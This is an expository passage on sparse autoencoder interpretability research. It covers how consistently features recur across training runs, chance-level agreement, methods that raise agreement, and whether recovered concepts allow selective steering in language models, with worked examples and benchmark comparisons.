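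The two measures can indicate very different levels of agreement for the same pair of SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million. The mean similarity of matched atoms was 0.454, and the two matchings chose the same partner for 67% of features, but only 2% of features counted as shared. When the smaller run used 50 million activations, 29% of features counted as shared, although its reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run.

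A threshold of 0.7 is also fairly lenient, since it allows atoms to be up to 46 degrees apart. In the dog and labrador example, the merged atom has a similarity of 0.707 with the true labrador atom. If one run learned the merged atom and another learned the true one, the two decoder atoms would count as the same feature.

### The chance level

As with activation MCC, chance matches keep the dictionary MCC of two unrelated dictionaries above zero. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random atoms has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. For the best match among 4,096 candidates, the approximation used earlier for chance correlations gives √(2 ln 4,096 / 768), or about 0.15, while a more exact calculation gives about 0.13. The share of features above 0.7 would be zero, since 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from the mean.

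The chance level is much higher in small tests. Song and colleagues' first synthetic experiment had 16 atoms in eight dimensions, where two random dictionaries have a similarity of about 0.6. The TopK SAE reached a similarity of 0.97 with the true atoms, far above chance, but a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty reached 0.63, which is hardly better than chance.

Trained atoms are not spread evenly over all directions, which can raise chance similarities. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked this by applying a random rotation to one of two trained dictionaries, which keeps the angles between its atoms but breaks any correspondence with the other dictionary. No rotated pair reached a similarity of 0.7. But the rotation also removes any shared tendency to follow the main directions of the data, so the chance level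 for trained dictionaries may be somewhat higher than this control suggests.

### Why one study found 30% and another 0.80

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of them. Song and colleagues reported a dictionary MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose also tested Pythia-160M and found that 42% of features were shared, so the difference between models does not fully explain the gap between the two papers' results.

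The choice of measure explains part of the gap. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia test, features whose two matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, while the rest averaged 0.33. These averages put the overall mean above the 42% share but still below 0.80.

Several differences in the SAEs probably account for the rest. Song and colleagues used 16,384 features, half as many as Paulo and Belrose, who found that wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features. Song and colleagues also trained on the residual stream, which carries information between layers, instead of the output of a feedforward layer, and for each architecture they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. Training length has the opposite effect, because Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens and longer training increases overlap.

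The number of active features can matter even more. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that with 64 active features, 64% of features had a match in both other runs. This share fell to 56% with 128 active features and 3% with 256, though with 256 only 21% of features were active often enough to study.

The lower figure for Llama also cannot be attributed to the model alone, because its SAE had four times as many features as Pythia's.

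Song and colleagues found the highest agreement for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared these types on GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

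| SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These results and the earlier comparisons by Chen and colleagues support Paulo and Belrose, but the ReLU SAE's stability comes with worse reconstruction. Song and colleagues' standard SAE had many rarely active features, which lowered its average, so the ranking may depend on how well each team tuned its ReLU SAE.

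More training reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of a TopK SAE fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

### Which features come back

In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, features that were active more often had closer matches in other runs:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity |
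|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

The rise from 0.514 to 0.964 is large, but the first and last rows together contain only 1% of the features. Similarity also varies widely within a row, with a standard deviation of 0.295 in the second. Frequency therefore only weakly predicts whether a particular feature will reappear in another run. Lim and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Frequency alone scored 0.61, while six statistics from a single run together scored 0.87.

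The best single predictor of whether a feature reappeared in another dictionary was how close its atom was to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different atoms. They checked that crowded features were not just matching a neighbour of their true counterpart. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches were almost uncorrelated.

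Dictionary atoms that do not recur across training runs may still span a similar part of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the unstable atoms occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and that the subspace spanned by the unstable atoms was similar from run to run.

A synthetic test with 80 atoms in general directions and 20 in a single plane shows how this can happen. SAEs recovered the first group almost perfectly in every run, but features for the second group had a match in another run only about 25% of the time, which is as often as a single random direction in a plane would pass the 0.7 threshold. Uniqueness theory predicts this difference because the atoms in the plane violate the spark condition. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

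### Agreement as a substitute for truth

Song and colleagues propose using agreement between runs as a stand-in for recovery of the true dictionary. If two runs each learn an atom with a cosine similarity of c to the true one, and their errors point in unrelated directions, the two learned atoms have a similarity of about c² to each other. Agreement should then be lower than recovery. The table applies this rough rule to the averages from four synthetic tests, two by Song and colleagues and two by Wang and colleagues.

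| Test | Similarity to the true atoms | Agreement between runs | Agreement expected from unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song: 160 features for 80 true atoms | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Song: 80 features for 800 true atoms | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Wang: ordered SAE, 100 features for 100 atoms | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Wang: standard TopK SAE, 100 features for 100 atoms | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the SAE has twice as many features as it needs. Recovery is averaged over the 80 features matched to true atoms, but agreement is averaged over all 160. If the 80 matched features have an average agreement of 0.90, the other 80 must average about 0.64 to give the overall agreement of 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several features can represent the same atom about equally well, and each run selects a different set. A researcher who saw only the overall agreement would underestimate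 how much of the true dictionary the SAE had found.

In the second test, the SAE has too few features, and both scores fall. Song and colleagues found that such an SAE gives more features to common groups of atoms. The number of features for a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common received about 2.6 times as many. This would help explain why common features reappear more reliably on Pythia.

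From these experiments, Song and colleagues conclude that agreement is a practical lower bound on recovery. The last row of the table is a counterexample, because Wang and colleagues' standard SAEs were more similar to each other than to the true dictionary. Unrelated errors cannot explain this, so the runs must have made some of the same mistakes. Every run may have mixed the most common atom into other features, since that atom was active in more than 80% of the samples.

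In the dog and labrador example, such a shared bias would make every perfect run agree on the same merged atom.

Agreement detects some failures that other tests miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights and found that few features were stable, even though automatically generated descriptions of these features still predicted well where they were active. High agreement on the trained model therefore depends on something the model has learned, although a shared bias may still distort it.

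### Dictionaries of different sizes

Many researchers hope that SAEs will find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique, complete set of features that do not break down into simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

Their first method, stitching, inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE, so they carried information it lacked. Others could replace similar features it already had. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, but a large enough SAE might still be complete.

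Their second method trains a meta-SAE on the atoms of another SAE, to express each atom as a sparse combination of simpler directions. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Features in a larger SAE often decomposed into features like those in a smaller one, so making an SAE larger does not guarantee simpler units.

In the Einstein result, the SAE may have merged several concepts into one atom, as with the labrador, or the language model may have a separate direction for Einstein that happens to lie close to the other three. If the Einstein atom were exactly a sum of the other three, the activation for "Einstein" would also have a code with those three features active, so codes with up to three active features would not be unique. Sparsity would favour the single Einstein feature, while a preference for simpler units would favour the other three,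 so activations alone could not determine which description is canonical.

Peng and colleagues found more continuity between sizes. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two large text embedding models. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 atoms had a match above 0.7 in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

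Sometimes a general feature disappeared as the SAE grew, then returned as the SAE grew further. A feature for words beginning with "a" did this, but not when the smaller SAEs had as many active features as the largest ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that this kind of splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features.

The two papers are compatible, since a 70% match leaves many features that change with the SAE's size. Peng and colleagues describe one such feature, from an SAE with 4,096 features, which responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate features for these. Their evidence suggests that a stable core of features exists, but Leask and colleagues show why one should not assume that any particular feature belongs to it.

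### Raising agreement

One way to make runs agree is to restrict the atoms. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every atom to be a weighted average of data points, and reduces the data to 32,000 cluster centres to make this practical. A relaxed version lets atoms move a short distance from these averages. On the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average similarity between runs from 0.542 for a TopK SAE to 0.927, while the explained variance barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.3%.

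Some of this gain may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at a cluster centre, in a fixed order. If different runs use the same centres, they start with the same dictionary and differ only in their encoders.

The constraint also makes the atoms more alike. The highest similarity between two atoms in the same dictionary rose from 0.728 to 0.973, an angle of 13 degrees, which makes their coefficients harder to tell apart when there is noise. The stable rank, which measures how evenly the atoms spread over different directions, fell from 142 to 6, so a single direction accounts for about 17% of the atoms' total squared length, up from 0.7%. Fel and colleagues regard the lower rank as useful structure, but a common direction also raises the similarity that unrelated atoms have by chance.

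A test with known objects provides better evidence. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each object had a feature that detected it. The relaxed SAE's accuracy was 0.94 on DINOv2, compared with 0.81 for TopK. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the number of possible objects, so the improvement is substantial. The constraint seems to help with more than agreement, at least for images.

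Wang and colleagues' ordered SAE is designed to give every feature a fixed place in the dictionary. During training, it reconstructs activations from only its first few features, with the cutoff varying over all positions. This encourages an order in which the most useful features come first. A Matryoshka SAE similarly orders a few groups of features, but does not fix the order within each group.

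Wang and colleagues offer a proof that, under the spark condition, the best ordered SAE recovers the true atoms in order of frequency. They claim in the proof that minimising the average loss over all cutoffs also minimises the loss of the full dictionary, which is not true in general. For example, suppose two atoms are 45 degrees apart and only one is active at a time. If training uses only the first feature more than half of the time, representing both atoms with that feature gives a lower average loss than the true dictionary does.

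In Wang and colleagues' synthetic test, ordering nevertheless raised similarity to the true atoms from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 4,096 features, the first 1,024 features of the ordered dictionaries agreed better between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the first 2,048 did not. Over the whole dictionary, the ordered version had lower agreement and slightly worse reconstruction.

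A third approach is to train many SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The main drawback is having to train the extra SAEs. Selecting features because they recur also guarantees some of the improvement in stability. During the further training, some features moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests those directions are useful for reconstruction.

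### Should consistency be a standard requirement?

Song and colleagues argue that every paper on SAEs should report agreement between runs. If a feature depends on the random seed, other researchers may be unable to reproduce a finding about it, and they have to relabel features after each training run. Agreement is especially useful when the training data are private, because outsiders cannot check a feature against the data.

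Labels also carry over between similar atoms. A language model rated how close in meaning the descriptions of matched features were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs whose atoms had a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the difference is large.

Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from disagreement between runs that an SAE is one useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model really uses. Features without a match can still have clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, although its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the others. Discarding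 all of these would lose some informative ones.

Song and colleagues reply that even a practical description is more useful if its parts are stable. They accept that features from a single run are valuable for exploration, but want stronger evidence before anyone uses them to support claims about causes or safety. Another objection is that researchers should care more about circuits, the mechanisms that features form together. Song and colleagues answer that a circuit is hard to verify if its components change from run to run.

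The case for comparing dictionaries across seeds is strongest when a claim concerns an individual feature. If researchers say that a model has a feature for a particular concept, they should check that the feature does not depend on the seed. If they only want an SAE that reconstructs activations or predicts a label, they can test that directly. Ghosh and colleagues recommend something similar, because several of their performance measures were already close to their final values when few individual features were reproducible.

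A required agreement score would also be easy to raise without learning better features. Two SAEs with the same frozen random decoder would agree perfectly on their atoms. Starting every run from the same weights can also raise agreement, though by less. Paulo and Belrose report that all the Gemma Scope SAEs used the same random seed, and they think this helped another team match features across layers. Any standard would therefore need to require independent starting weights and evidence besides agreement.

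A single average also doesn't show which features are reliable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports average similarity, the share of features with a close match, and the stricter share that Paulo and Belrose use. A claim about one feature is better judged by how often that feature reappears across training runs than by any of these measures. Estimating this takes several runs, although Lim and colleagues' statistics offer a first check that needs less compute. Their predictor, fitted on Pythia-70M, worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as predictors fitted to those models. On GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until they rescaled its inputs, after which its AUROC was 0.77.

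## Concept recovery and selective steering in language models

A feature that recurs across training runs is reproducible, but it may not represent the concept on its label. Researchers can test the label on text they generate themselves, because they then know which concepts each sentence contains. They can check whether each feature varies with only one concept (correlational disentanglement) and whether changing the feature inside the model changes only that concept (interventional disentanglement). Mueller and colleagues ran both tests on the same SAEs and found that most features varied with a single concept, but changing one of them often changed several concepts.

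### Sentences with known concepts

Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The labels vary independently by default. To create correlations, the team made positive sentiment more common in the training sentences about science, but kept the labels uncorrelated in the test sentences.

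They passed the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained four types of SAE on the activations. Two were ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs. The third, SpADE, activates the features whose stored vectors lie closest to the activation, so it can represent concepts with less regular shapes. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences. A theorem guarantees recovery when few concepts change at a time, but they paired sentences at random, so an average of about 2.4 of the four concepts changed.

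The baselines were public SAEs trained on large collections of natural text, an SAE with random weights, and the raw activations with each coordinate treated as a feature. Linear probes trained on the labels showed what a supervised method could achieve.

### Recovery under correlation

To calculate activation MCC, Mueller and colleagues turned the four concepts into eleven yes-or-no labels, such as "past tense" or "science". For each label, they chose the feature that correlated best with it on the training data, then measured that correlation on the test sentences.

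The supervised probes did much better than any SAE until the training correlation reached 0.9, when the probes' scores fell sharply. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods for anyone who already knows which concepts to look for. SSAEs and TopK SAEs were generally the best of the SAEs trained on the grammar. The public SAEs did about as well, despite never being trained on these sentences. When the team correlated past tense with passive voice instead, the results were similar, except that the public SAEs recovered past tense much better than the others.

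The scores for probes and SpADE were stable up to a correlation of 0.5, and those for SSAEs up to 1.0. However, 1.0 may overstate the actual correlation between science and positive sentiment. The paper describes sentiment as uniform outside science, so at this setting every science sentence would be positive, but so would a third of the others. If the four domains were equally common, the correlation would be only 0.58. Science would be nested within positive sentiment, as labrador is within dog.

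Splitting a concept into yes-or-no labels can also give a good representation a low score. Suppose a feature is −1 for negative sentences, 0 for neutral ones and 1 for positive ones. It represents sentiment perfectly, but its absolute correlation is 0.87 with each of the labels "positive" and "negative" and 0 with "neutral", an average of 0.58. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with several values, avoids splitting them this way and compares ten methods across six concepts, five geometries and four models.

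### Many features for each concept

The DCI-ES scores help explain why MCC was well below 1. For every type of SAE, disentanglement (D), informativeness (I) and explicitness (E) were high, but completeness (C) was low. Most features therefore responded to one concept, and a simple probe could predict every concept from the code, but each concept was spread across many features.

Mueller and colleagues also trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. For most SAEs, probe performance levelled off at about ten features per concept. With ReLU SAEs, it was still improving between 10 and 50 features, possibly because these SAEs were hardly sparse. Nearly half of their features were active on a typical input, compared with under 3% for TopK SAEs.

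This pattern supports recovery up to a linear map, but not up to permutation and scaling, which would require one feature per concept. The evidence for linear recovery is also limited, because high I and E in such wide codes show only that the concepts are linearly predictable. Linear probes could already predict them from the raw activations with near-perfect accuracy.

A high D also indicates that the features form largely separate groups, one for each concept. But in tests by Joshi and colleagues, D rose as the code got wider, even though every feature mixed several factors. So a high D is weaker evidence of separation with thousands of features and only four concepts than it would be in a small code.

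### Steering one feature at a time

Because D was high, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering would be selective. They expected failures to come from features too weak to change their own concept, not from features that changed other concepts.

To steer a concept, they took its most correlated feature and set it to five times the highest value it had reached on the training data. They decoded the edited code, added back the SAE's original reconstruction error, and let the model continue. Probes on the final layer then measured how much the log-odds of each label changed. Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in label j after steering the top feature for label i. The two scores are

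selectivity of feature i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ|Δᵢⱼ|,

independence of label i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ|Δⱼᵢ|.

Both sums exclude labels from the same concept as i, since making a sentence more scientific, for example, should make it less like fantasy. Selectivity is high if the feature has little effect on labels other than its own. Independence is high if the features for other concepts have little effect on the label.

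The table gives the average scores for SAEs trained at two levels of correlation between science and positive sentiment.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
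| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

These scores are ratios with no upper limit, and a score of 1 means that the intended change is as large as all the unintended changes combined. If the sums of unintended changes draw on all eleven labels, each has eight terms on average, so a feature that moved every label equally would score about 0.13. On that basis, a selectivity of 0.29 means that the intended label moved roughly 2.3 times as much as the average unrelated one, and the best average in the table, 0.84, means that it moved roughly 6.7 times as much. The scores somewhat understate selectivity for binary concepts, because a shift from present to past changes two labels and so counts twice.

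Steering therefore favoured the intended concept, but with substantial side effects. Some features were much better than average, and the highest independence score for a single label was 1.67. Stronger correlation in the training data had no consistent effect. It lowered the TopK SAE's selectivity on Pythia but raised it on Gemma.

A single top feature may be a poor choice for steering when ten features share a concept. Mueller and colleagues also cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's finding that the features that detect a concept in the input barely overlap with those that control it in the output. They therefore repeated the test with features chosen by their gradients, which estimate how strongly each feature affects the probe's output. These features had much larger effects, but their selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

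### Features that do not interact

Side effects could arise because features interfere with one another inside the model. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added their effects on a label, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. They call features disjoint if the two match. For steering strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation, R² between the summed and joint effects was at least 0.98 in every case they report.

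For SSAEs, this result is automatic because they edit the final layer, where the probes also measure the outcome, and both the edits and the probes are linear. For the other SAEs, a high R² could occur despite a modest interaction. For example, if the separate effects added up to 0.2, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at the five strengths, and the combined effect were always 0.5 lower, R² would still be 0.98. The test still shows that interactions were small compared with the range of steering effects, so they are unlikely to explain the poor selectivity.

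### Why recovery does not guarantee control

A small example shows how features can be perfectly recovered and have additive effects but still fail to be selective. Let s be 1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones, and let t be 1 for past tense and −1 for present. Suppose that an SAE has one feature equal to s and another equal to t, and that the later layers compute

log-odds of positive = 4s,

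log-odds of past = 4t + s.

The second output identifies the tense of every sentence correctly. If s and t are independent, it also predicts sentiment no better than chance. But setting s to 5 in a positive present-tense sentence changes the log-odds of "past" from −3 to 1, so the output indicates the past tense. The later layers use the sentiment direction for two outputs, which affects accuracy only when someone steers along that direction.

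Mueller and colleagues checked that each final-layer probe performed at chance on unrelated concepts, and took this as evidence that the probes did not cause the side effects. The example shows that this check isn't sufficient. Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest score, so a probe's log-odds can shift with an unrelated concept without changing its decisions on ordinary sentences.

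In SSAEs, there are no later layers to spread the effect, so the side effects must come from overlap between the SAE's atoms and the probes' directions. Recovery scores can fail to reflect this overlap because they and steering depend on different parts of an SAE. Activation MCC and DCI depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, while steering moves the activation along the feature's atom. This is why, in Chanin's audit, shuffling an SAE's atoms sharply lowered its causal editing score but hardly affected its probing score.

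A feature can also track a variable without controlling it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an activation whose two coordinates are always equal, followed by layers that read only the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect on the output.

A score that depends only on a network's activations and outputs on ordinary text cannot always determine the effect of steering. Suppose those activations vary only along a horizontal axis. Two networks could then give identical outputs on all of that text but respond differently to a vertical push. Any such score would be the same for both networks. Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by computing the network's gradient or by making the intervention.

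### The intervention tests in SAEBench

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, includes four tests that change features. They differ from Mueller and colleagues' test mainly in how many features they change and whether they run the rest of the model.

| Test | Change to the code | What should change | What should stay the same | Runs the later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Set the features for an unwanted concept to zero | A probe's reliance on that concept | The probe's use of the intended concept | No |
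| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Set the features for one class to zero | The probe for that class | The probes for other classes | No |
| RAVEL | Copy some feature values from one entity to another | One attribute, such as a city's country | Other attributes, such as its language | Yes |
| Unlearning | Make biology features negative when they are active | Answers about dangerous biology | Answers on unrelated subjects | Yes |
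| Mueller and colleagues | Set one feature to five times its maximum | One concept | The other concepts | Yes, except for SSAEs |

In one version of SCR, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can use gender to predict profession. They switch off the features that contribute most to a separate gender probe, then test the first probe on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

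(accuracy after the change − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before),

where the best possible accuracy comes from a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and the best possible is 0.95, the score is 0.5.

TPP uses several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted probes minus the average drop for the others. If switching off the accountant features lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 0.15 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.01, those features contribute 0.14. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines the score the same way, but the formula printed for SAEBench has the opposite sign, which would give a good SAE a negative score.

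Karvonen and colleagues set features to zero because this requires finding all the features that represent a concept, whereas steering can succeed by changing only a few. SCR and TPP therefore test for completeness as well as isolation. The main results use 20 features, which is enough to cover the ten or so that each concept needed in Mueller and colleagues' data. Setting features to zero also keeps them within their normal range, unlike setting them to five times their maximum. But SCR and TPP apply their probes to the same layer as the SAE, so neither can detect whether later layers use one direction for several outputs.

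RAVEL, which supplies the causal editing score, tests the model's output. Training on 7,000 examples selects features that change the chosen attribute and preserve the others. RAVEL therefore tests whether some group of features allows selective control, not whether the most correlated feature does. The original SAE scored 0.697 in Chanin's audit. For reference, a supervised method that also learns its own directions scored 0.87.

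On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on SCR, TPP and RAVEL at commonly used sparsity levels. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, SCR scores fell for most other SAE types, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million features, both SCR and TPP scores fell as width increased. This fits Mueller and colleagues' finding that concepts spread over many features, though Chanin, on the basis of an audit, advises against relying on SCR and TPP.

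Matryoshka SAEs did not show their SCR advantage on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent concepts such as professions less clearly. Their benchmark also gave higher TPP scores to SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B than to SAEs trained on the finished model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the random model start from lower accuracy. These differences between models are a reason to be cautious about Mueller and colleagues' results for Pythia-70M, an even smaller model. However, the simple concepts they used were easy to predict even in that model.

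### Larger models and more features

Tests on four concepts in sentences generated from a grammar are enough to show that correlational scores can miss side effects, but not how often they do in practice. In 2026, several groups studied interventions on models with up to nine billion parameters, but none repeated the full comparison with DCI-ES.

Guo and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming a country's language. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a feature-importance method ranked 39 features of Gemma-2-9B. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, but the importance method also did poorly in the broader comparison. It identified the feature with the largest steering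 effect in three of 28 cases, compared with 16 for the gradient and one for a linear probe's coefficients.

When Guo and colleagues switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe was at a disadvantage because it read only the last token. For three of the models, it predicted almost no effect for about a third of the features, even though the gradient showed one. Usually these features were active only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In a further analysis, averaging over tokens removed most of this problem, but probes still overstated the effects of steering.

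The gradient predictions were close to the actual effects when Guo and colleagues steered features by an amount equal to their maximum activation. At five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity at five times the maximum, so their scores may not apply to weaker steering. Guo and colleagues measured only the effect on the correct answer, so their results do not show which features have the fewest side effects.

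In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) studied the side effects of steering with 300 features in each of four models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's atom to the activation at the last token and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Duan also scored whether the effect on the output had the same direction in different texts.

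Statistics computed before steering, such as how close an atom is to its neighbours, helped predict scores for both consistency and side effects. When Duan used these statistics to select new features, the selected features did better on both scores in GPT-2. The improvement was reliable only for consistency in Pythia-70M and only for side effects in Llama, and it was partial in Gemma-2-2B. Duan expects atoms in crowded regions to disturb more features, whereas Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear in other training runs. If both are right, the features most likely to reappear may also have more side effects when steered.

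Duan's features have no concept labels, and the count includes every later change as a side effect. But some changes are appropriate, since strengthening "Wimbledon" should probably strengthen "tennis" too. *Stories in Space* (2026) finds that steering one concept shifts a model's beliefs about others, and the size of the shift correlates with the distance between the concepts (0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story themes).

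The same question arises in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models along two axes of cultural values without an SAE. With the basic method, movement along the unintended axis was 72% to 81% as large as movement along the intended one. In survey data, the two axes have a correlation of 0.474 across countries. If both are measured in standard deviations, a model that reproduced this correlation would move about 47% as far along the second axis as along the first. The correlation across countries could therefore account for much of the unintended movement, but probably not all of it.
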